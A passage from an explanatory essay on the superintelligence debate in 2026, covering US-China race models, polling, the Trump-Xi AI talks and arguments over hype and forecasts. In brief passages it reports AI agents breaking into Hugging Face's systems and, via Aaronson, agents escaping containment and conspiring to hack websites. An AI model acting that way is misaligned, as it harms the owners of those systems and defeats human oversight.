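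A loss of control would also hurt the country that had slowed down, so a fuller model would lower other payoffs too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. Its formulas can be applied to two countries that are level in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. Mutual slowing is then stable if losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. A country would slow down while its rival raced only if that ratio were at least about 8.9. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built lowers both thresholds.

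In this model, a long American lead makes the United States more willing to slow down but China less willing, because a country that expects to lose if both slow down has more reason to gamble. As the lead grows, China's threshold for joining a mutual slowdown rises from 1.6 towards 4.2. Aschenbrenner expected the opposite, that China would accept a deal once it saw it could not win. However, he also wanted to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In the model, a smaller prize for the winner does make slowing down more attractive to both sides.

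Roussel and colleagues show that slowing down can be in a country's interest under certain conditions, but not that those conditions hold today. They leave out much, including a third country, domestic politics, and the chance to respond to a rival's actions. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

### Shared danger and verification

If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters which country builds it. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee, hoped that the people building it in China would see this and agree to "mutual slowing". Supporters of racing can reply that careful developers might be able to control it, and then it would matter a great deal whether a democracy or a dictatorship had it. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictator with loyal robot police could never be overthrown. This reply is reasonable if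 the risk is small or America would manage it much better than China. It is less convincing when the race is close, because that is when a country is most tempted to cut corners on safety.

Even if both governments wanted to slow down, each would need to check that the other was doing so. Roussel and colleagues accept that a lack of verification could prevent a pause that was in both countries' interest. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes. The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which satellites and sales records can help reveal. But a data centre that runs chatbots can also train new models, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, which would make a secret project easier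 to hide over time.

### Are Reagan and Gorbachev a good precedent?

Sanders answers the race argument with a comparison to the Cold War. As Trump prepared to receive Xi at the White House in September 2026, Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had been smart enough to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev, "a communist", and work out a treaty that protected humanity. He probably meant their 1987 treaty, which banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

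The nuclear comparison shows that bitter rivals can make and verify an agreement when both fear the same disaster. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump talks about AI as something a country can win, so before making such an agreement he would have to accept that winning might not be worth much.

Aschenbrenner had already criticised this kind of comparison in a footnote to his 2024 essay. In the 1980s each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated by building a few more would have gained very little. With superintelligence, he argued, a country that cheated and got a few months ahead could gain everything, so no treaty could hold. This is the strongest objection to Sanders's comparison, but it depends on a short lead being decisive and on the cheating country being able to control what it built. If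 either condition fails, cheating becomes less attractive and a treaty easier to keep.

Reagan and Gorbachev also had an easier job in one respect, because their governments owned the missiles and could order soldiers to destroy them. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems and earn money from the models and data centres that a treaty would have to limit.

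## Do voters accept the China argument, and what have talks with Beijing changed?

Most Americans choose safety over speed when pollsters ask them to pick between the two, even when the question mentions China. Politicians have kept arguing anyway that the US is in a race with China, and in the autumn of 2026 Trump did so while negotiating with Xi Jinping about AI. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has announced a plan to slow development.

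### How voters weigh safety against China

In July 2024 *Time* magazine reported a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which voters chose between moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI" and taking "a careful, controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. According to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach.

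The question doesn't quite support Public Citizen's conclusion that Americans reject competition with China as a reason to leave AI unregulated, because the careful option included a national security argument. A voter whose priority was beating China could have chosen it to keep dangerous tools out of Beijing's hands. *Time* also reported a second question that named China, in which about a quarter of voters wanted to build powerful AI quickly to outpace China, while half wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building it.

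Later polls found majorities of about the same size:

| Poll | Careful option | Rival mentioned | Support for the careful option |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | Keep dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries | Being "the first country" | 75% in each party |
| Gallup, September 2025 | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | None | 80% |
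| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | "Countries like China" | 8 in 10 |

Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that wants the United States to win the technological competition with China, so it had no obvious interest in a result that favoured going slower. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. About eight in ten people in the same survey also said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, though they disagreed on whether it was ahead. Most respondents must therefore have wanted both the rules and the lead, so many voters apparently don't accept the race argument's assumption that the country has to choose between them.

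Support for the careful option was about 80% in both the Gallup and Fox polls, which suggests that naming China, as Fox did, loses it few supporters. The comparison is rough because Gallup's respondents had to accept slower development, while Fox's careful option mentioned no drawback, which probably made it easier to choose. Naming China may also persuade some people to favor speed. In the Fox poll, 2 in 10 wanted to move rapidly, compared with the 5% who told the Future of Life Institute that companies should develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible. But the institute, unlike Fox, offered several options in between.

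Pollsters could measure the effect of mentioning China by asking a random half of a sample a question that mentions it and the other half the same question without it. With 1,000 people in each half, support near 80% and a design effect of 1.85, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.8 points. An experiment of that size would be too small to detect a shift of two or three points, but it would easily detect one large enough to change which side had the majority.

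There is less evidence on joint limits. The closest comes from the University of Maryland survey, in which a majority supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. That treaty would be much narrower than one on superintelligence, and a voter might support it but think the broader one impossible to enforce.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Four days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that they had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The Biden administration had held one such meeting, in Geneva in 2024. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington, in the first such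 talks under Trump. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that they had met by 24 September.

Trump played the subject down in public. Before he met Xi that day, he wrote that Super Intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026)). During the same visit, Xi urged safeguards that would keep AI "under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). The two positions are closer than they sound, because Xi could call for human control as a goal without accepting any particular rule.

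By 26 September both governments had published nearly identical accounts of their agreement to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and open a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts. The White House wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing said "in November". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight.

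CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The incident channel could be useful even if neither country slows AI development. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and the channel would let Washington quickly explain that nobody had ordered it. That would work only if Beijing believed the explanation, and the channel would not limit what companies build. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

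### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

The leaders met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Their disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)).

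Back at the White House the next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong). Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements.

Chinese records confirm only part of this:

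| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Announced in September | Announced in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Announced in September | Announced in September |
| Using the name "super intelligence" | The White House said the leaders had agreed on it | Beijing "respects" the name but writes "AI" |
| Keeping AI under human control | Bessent described an agreement on military decisions | Xi called for it in general terms |
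| "Joint guardrails" | Trump announced them on 20 November | Not in Xinhua's accounts of the meeting |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article doesn't describe Xi's proposal as an agreement. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence (Trump's own term, translated into Chinese). Neither account mentions military AI, the dialogue planned for November or the incident channel.

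The gaps don't show that Trump and Bessent made anything up. Official accounts of such meetings are short and leave a lot out, and Xi's words fit what Bessent described. But if China later let an AI system launch an attack, Washington would have no written Chinese commitment to cite. In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

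The scope of the military understanding is also unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Some warships already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, who would be too slow. Bessent's first wording would seem to forbid this, but his second might not. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

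Americans would probably welcome such a rule. In a February 2026 survey by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. But the rule would limit how armies use AI, so either country could follow it and still build a superintelligence. An officer who approved every strike recommended by a much more intelligent machine would be involved in the decision but have little control over it.

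### A warning in the Party's journal

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", a term I. J. Good coined in 1965. According to jacquesthibs' summary, AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival in such an event. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely, as something like an "intelligence burst".

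Matt Sheehan, an American analyst who studies China's AI policy, said an article in *Qiushi* contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Officials read *Qiushi* to learn how the Party wants them to think. But jacquesthibs cautions that the article may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article also doesn't call for slowing AI development.

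The article weakens one common reason for racing, the belief that China's leaders would never take the danger seriously. Xi's remarks about human control three days later are further evidence against that belief. If an official journal can publish a warning to Party members that AI might threaten human survival, an American negotiator could at least raise the subject without having to explain it first.

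But someone who favours racing could cite the same article. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that China would race once its leaders grasped how important AGI was, and an official who believes in an intelligence explosion may well want to cause one first. Chinese companies are already talking about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the general concept "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take AGI seriously but do not yet think much about superintelligence. If so, they could set off the process that *Qiushi* described without aiming to.

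### Who changed their argument?

The White House changed its argument a little. In September Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", but in November he promised guardrails together with China, which he also wants to beat. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs still had to keep their lead. In June he had called China getting ahead the biggest risk on AI, and now he described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers.

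This argument is more modest than "whoever wins AI wins" and gives less support to building superintelligence. Defending a hospital's network requires models that are good at finding and fixing security flaws, but they could still be far from superhuman in most other fields. An American lead also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from an American company's agents.

Bessent also said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips. If he is right, the United States could perhaps slow down somewhat without losing its lead, as long as its chip controls held. He did not draw that conclusion, and in early December the best Chinese models were only about three months behind the best American ones, despite China's worse chips.

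People who favour a hard line on China had little reason to change their minds. After the May summit, Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged that strategic competition "remains unchanged" and that future talks would manage tensions and test commitments without settling the main conflicts. That still describes the autumn fairly well. Each side can test the September agreements by seeing whether the officials meet and the channel opens, but neither can test the "joint guardrails" until someone defines them. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts interviewed after the Washington summit likewise saw a shared risk but continuing competition.

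Amodei was also still making the race argument ten days after Trump mentioned joint guardrails. He rejected a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Advocates of a pause can now point out that Xi has asked for coordination on AI safety in two meetings with Trump, which makes it harder to claim that Beijing would never discuss an agreement. Discussing risks is still a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Neither Sanders nor Lifland had changed his position by early December. Lifland's plan to pause first and negotiate during the pause depends on China making a deal before it catches up, and neither government has published anything about the talks that shows it would. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

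## Is the talk of superintelligence hype?

Critics who call the talk of superintelligence "hype" can mean that the people talking about it stand to gain, that the technology is still far off, or that AI companies are heavily overvalued. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. For example, a company could exaggerate to sell its shares and still build superintelligence within three years, and an honest researcher could expect it in 2028 and be wrong by fifty years.

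On Friday 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Yet Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that in the same week the Nasdaq share index, which is full of technology companies, lost everything it had gained since January.

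### Do the people talking about it stand to gain?

Several Republicans in Congress suspect that AI companies' warnings are a way to make money. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, calling the warnings "rent-seeking", or trying to profit from government favours instead of better products. He thought the companies wanted Washington to "lock us into market dominance". Senator Rick Scott of Florida said businesses had often asked him for regulation when he was governor because they wanted less competition. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later.

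Critics on the left have made a similar charge for years, that a product sounds more valuable if it might end the world. O'Sullivan (2025) adds in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology "prophets" present a godlike superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Anyone who believes both claims will see no point in banning the technology and will want to leave it to the companies.

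These two accusations don't fit together well, since Cruz thinks the companies want the government to take charge and O'Sullivan thinks they want to stay in charge themselves. There is some evidence for each. Amodei has asked Congress for a law, while six companies signed a nonbinding White House accord. Cruz's suspicion is most reasonable when a company asks for a licensing system, because a start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers. It is less reasonable when rules cover only the largest developers, as California's do, because those rules burden the companies that Cruz thinks want protection.

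Companies can also benefit commercially from optimism about superintelligence. In his August essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promised people superintelligence "in the next few years" and called it surprising that so many developers' talk was "filled with doom". He asked why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would "rush to build that future". His rivals should have to answer that question, but Meta also gains if the public thinks of superintelligence as a helpful personal tool. If commercial interest can explain both the warnings and the reassurance, people can't use it to decide which to believe.

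Wang's post shows how hard it is to separate sincere warnings from promotion. He wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", which is an unusual way to promote Meta. After the post caused alarm, he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months for safety. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also praised Zuckerberg for urging every company to spend most of its computing power on customers instead of on self-improving AI. The warning may have been sincere, but by the end of the day it also made Meta look like the careful company.

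Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had not so much trust, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. But distrust doesn't seem to make people dismiss the danger. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% were both distrustful and concerned. This makes sense, because someone who thinks the executives are careless or greedy has another reason to worry about what they are building.

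### What do warnings prove?

Some insiders have given up or risked money to speak freely. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic, about two months before the company's stock market debut. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand and let him keep his shares. Others have said things that embarrass their employers while keeping their jobs. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

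Others who have raised the alarm have no AI product to sell. Hinton left Google before he began his warnings. Gary Marcus has criticised the industry's claims for years, but in September 2026 he passed on warnings from Coxon and Terence Tao in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026). He called Tao perhaps the most respected living mathematician. Two years earlier, Tao had been optimistic about people and machines working side by side.

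A costly act is good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. How much a warning should count depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no danger. Suppose that a chief executive who profits from alarm would sound it 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real. Hearing it would then tell a listener nothing. Now suppose that an employee would resign and give up a fortune 5% of the time if the danger was real, and 1% of the time if it wasn't. A listener who had put the danger at 10% before the resignation should afterwards put it at about 36%:

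(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.36

With these illustrative numbers, the executive's motive makes the warning useless as evidence, but the listener's estimate stays at the original 10%. A roofer who says that a roof leaks wants the job, but the owner can check by looking at the ceiling when it rains. Cruz may be right about the companies' motives, but that wouldn't show that AI is safe.

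The number of warnings also matters less if they aren't independent. After Wang's post, the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly listed earlier warnings and asked how many more the country needed, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked much the same question. But AI researchers read the same essays, work in the same few companies and often know each other. If ten of them give warnings based on the same mistaken assumption, the later warnings add very little evidence to the first.

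### Why do sceptics think it is far off?

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Its subtitle presents it as an alternative to seeing AI as a potential superintelligence. By "normal" they mean that people stay in charge of the technology and that it changes the world slowly. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. They expect slow change because someone has to turn an invention into useful products, and organisations then have to learn how to work with them. American factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power, largely because their owners had to rearrange buildings and jobs around electric motors.

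The argument has since become more conditional. In a July keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He compared AI to the industrial revolution and told the audience, "We're not AI skeptics." He doubts that any milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

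In September Narayanan explained why he did not think such a break was close. Anthropic had published a chart showing that AI was doing more and more of the company's research tasks, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. He answered that they were running together several steps, any of which might fail to lead to the next:

1. A researcher hands a task to AI.
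2. AI completes the task without help.
3. AI runs the whole research process.
4. The field advances faster.
5. AI improves itself in a closed loop.
6. Each improvement speeds up the next one so much that progress explodes.

His main evidence comes from software. At many companies, AI now writes nearly all the code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He thinks people will keep doing work that nobody can specify as a task, such as noticing that a project addresses the wrong question. Science may be a second example. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures, and AI could make this worse if everyone takes ideas from similar models.

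Narayanan also thinks that recursive self-improvement, even if it happened, might not produce superintelligence, because the remaining obstacles are outside the AI. For example, an AI might invent a heart drug in an afternoon, but it would still take years to learn whether patients who take it live longer. Yet he takes the closed loop seriously enough to call it a better target for regulation than superintelligence itself. His position is close to the approach in Casar's "skinny bill", although Casar expects something much more dangerous.

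Other sceptics reject more of the companies' story. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for many unrelated kinds of software, that chatbots string likely words together without understanding them, and that employers use the hype to replace workers with something worse. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a 2026 talk on AI in education, Watters objects even to Narayanan and Kapoor's label. Sinha thinks that utopian promises and panic about rogue machines rest on the same bad metaphors, and counts at least one such panic a year since 2023.

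Bender and Hanna's point about understanding is a good reason to check a chatbot's legal brief for invented cases, which can look just like real ones, but it is a weaker reason to think that superintelligence is far off. A proof is valid if each step follows from the earlier ones, whether or not the program that wrote it understood them, and a computer virus can shut down a hospital without understanding what a hospital is.

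Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, raises a different problem, that learning more gets harder the more one already knows. This is a warning against assuming that AI will progress steadily from grade-school arithmetic to the Navier–Stokes problem and then to curing every disease. There is good evidence that progress can get harder in this way. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chips kept improving because companies kept hiring researchers. If AI can do research, companies could add researchers much faster than by training people.

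### Why do others think it is near?

The most detailed case that superintelligence is near is *AI 2027*, the scenario that Vance read, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company builds an AI in March 2027 that codes better than the company's best engineers. The company uses thousands of copies to speed up its own research, within months has an AI that is better than its best researchers, and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. Even at the time, most of the authors thought the real events would probably take longer. At the end of 2025 they published a new model that put fully automated coding about three years later than their old one had, and in 2026 they moved their dates earlier as coding agents improved.

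Forecasters ought to change their dates when they learn something, though critics sometimes treat such revisions as an admission that the whole idea was wrong. A change from 2027 to 2030 would also make little difference to a government that needs five years to write a law. The revisions do show that nobody should plan around one particular year.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, doubts that superintelligence is imminent but gives a good summary of the evidence for it. METR measures how long a software task would take a skilled person, then finds the longest tasks that AI completes half the time. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Suppose that AI can now do tasks of 8 hours. A year's work for one person is about 2,000 hours, or 250 times as long, which is eight doublings away:

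- At seven months per doubling, AI would get there in 56 months, or about four and a half years.
- At three and a half months per doubling, it would take 28 months, or a little over two years.

The trend could slow, and an AI that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work. The tests also mostly cover software, so they are weak evidence of how well AI would do at nursing or diplomacy.

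METR estimated in November that AI's help has sped up the improvement of Anthropic's models. This is evidence against one part of Narayanan's argument, because automating research tasks seems to have produced faster progress, at least on tests, though it hasn't yet produced a closed loop.

Wang expects AI to automate the research that improves it. According to Lichtenberg, he wrote that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Narayanan describes very similar obstacles. The two mainly disagree about how long they will take to overcome, and Wang's post gives no evidence that they are minor.

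When superintelligence arrives could depend heavily on whether each round of AI self-improvement takes more or less time than the one before. Suppose that AI needs ten rounds to become superintelligent, and that the first takes 12 months. If each round takes 80% as long as the one before, all ten take about four and a half years, and superintelligence would arrive in 2031. If each takes 120% as long, they take about 26 years, and it would arrive in the 2050s. Nobody has good measurements of which case is closer to the truth.

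The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds the warning signs more persuasive than any such model. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world in their lifetimes. They said they would start to worry if AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million award. By September 2026 all of this had happened, and he complained that some sceptics had simply set new conditions.

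His complaint is fair when aimed at people who set such conditions and then ignored them. It doesn't apply to sceptics such as Narayanan, who make claims about how fast institutions change, because a proof doesn't contradict those claims. The people who chose the signs could also have been wrong to think they indicated approaching superintelligence, just as people once wrongly thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play grandmaster chess.

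### How good have the forecasts been?

In 2012 and 2013, before the current AI boom, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median answers for a 50% chance ranged from 2040 to 2050 across the groups. For all the experts together, the medians were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

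The experts expected superintelligence to come much later than that. They gave it a 10% chance within two years of such a machine and a 75% chance within 30 years. If the chance rises steadily in between, it reaches 50% after about 19 years, which suggests a date of around 2059. The 29 respondents from a list of the most cited authors in AI were more doubtful, with a median estimate of 50% within 30 years.

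This survey can't settle the argument, partly because 2040 is still in the future. Only 170 of the 549 people invited answered, and the response rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on AGI but 10% among members of a Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom also note that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when people are asked. Still, the survey shows that serious experts gave dates within most people's lifetimes long before companies began selling chatbots. In a poll at a 2006 conference, by contrast, 41% of respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

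Forecasts about particular achievements are easier to check. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, have done surprisingly badly on AI. Benjamin Todd, a writer who is more bullish than most, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". Some of the clearest misses come from Todd's article and from Williams:

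| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025 |
| Superforecasters, in Todd's scoring | OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | They reached $100 billion by July |
| Todd | AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | It scored 94% by September |

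Todd found that AI experts predicted progress better than superforecasters and the public but still underestimated its speed, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is what one would expect if executives exaggerate a little, but the superforecasters were further from the truth than they were. Williams also says that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the next five years has held up surprisingly well.

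After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, sceptics made their own mistake by judging the direction of research from one disappointing product. Altman had compared talking to GPT-5 with having an expert with a doctorate on call, but many users found it only slightly better than what they already had. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Two days after the release, David Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", because AI had not suddenly taken off. These critics were right that the product fell short of its advertising. But less than three weeks before the release, unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal score that superforecasters had thought so unlikely, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 13 months later.

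In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers not to treat disappointment with GPT-5 as support for their thesis, which is mostly about how slowly people put new technology to use. For the same reason, the proofs of 2026 don't refute it. Testing it would require measuring how much work businesses and hospitals hand over to AI, and how quickly.

None of these forecasts was about superintelligence. People who underestimated AI's mathematics scores may still be right that AI will take decades to surpass people at nearly everything, and Kokotajlo's good record up to 2026 is only modest evidence about 2028. But most of the errors were underestimates of AI's progress, so a sceptic's confidence that something is decades away should now count for less than it did in 2022.

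### What do the mathematical results show?

The results of late 2026 show that AI can contribute to some of the hardest intellectual work people do. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to answer since the 1930s. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the results that followed in ten days of November. Besides the Riemann proof, AI helped to separate major classes in algebraic complexity theory, and a 16-year-old student used her own AI pipeline to solve combinatorial conjectures on a laptop.

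Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that many people have misunderstood it. He gives several reasons not to expect the same everywhere else:

- Alpöge guided Claude for months, and Marcus thinks that current AI could not have done it alone.
- The work relied on Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote for Lean over many years.
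- The proof is 250,000 pages long, and nobody has yet drawn any general lessons from it about how to do mathematics.

He compares it to 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess using a brute-force method that turned out to have little other use.

The second reason is the most important. When a program can check an answer instantly and perfectly, AI can make a million attempts and keep the one that works. A doctor can't try a million treatments on a patient, and a diplomat usually gets one attempt at a negotiation. As Marcus predicted in 2024, methods that depend on such checking have helped mathematics more than other fields.

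AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how easily results can be checked. An engineer can run new code within minutes and measure whether a new training method improves a model's score. But the largest experiments take weeks and are expensive, and a better score may not mean a more useful model. If AI's advantage in fields with checkable results carries over to AI research, it could speed up recursive self-improvement long before AI is good at diplomacy.

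The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software. Williams notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used programs in 2026. The need for human guidance may also be shrinking. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, but the Navier–Stokes run took less than four days. However, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing that work.

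VentureBeat points out that people still set the agenda, supplied the first strategies and had to make sense of the results. So the proofs don't show that AI can decide which problems matter or that it has goals of its own. They also don't show that a system with superhuman mathematical ability would be hard to control, because that depends on how it behaves. The July attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence on that.

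Wang called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis". That may be true of the intellectual difficulty, but it leaves out most of what the bomb required. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them built and ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium. A brilliant machine could also need factories, materials and time, in which case it would change the world more slowly than its intelligence suggests.

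Williams concludes that the best sceptical arguments concern speed and scale: AI may improve itself more slowly than people such as Kokotajlo expect, superintelligence may be less powerful, and society may take longer to change. None shows that AI is moving in some other direction. He therefore thinks sceptics like himself have to admit that superintelligence might be close, and that governments should take this possibility into account. This seems right, though how much governments should do depends on how likely it is and what the precautions would cost.

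### Can investors lose money on a technology that works?

AI shares fell heavily in the autumn of 2026, while AI was making some of its most impressive advances. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq dropped 5.5% on 5 November alone, to about 12% below its October record. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The investor worries that Reuters reported were about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the midterm results would slow the construction of data centres, not about whether the technology works.

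The price of a share depends on the profits that investors expect, so it can fall even if the company's products improve. Meta's spending is a good example. Lichtenberg reports that the company expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly because of AI. Suppose that it spends $140 billion on equipment that lasts five years, and that investors want a return of 10% a year. The equipment would have to bring in about $37 billion a year in extra profit:

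140 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = 36.9

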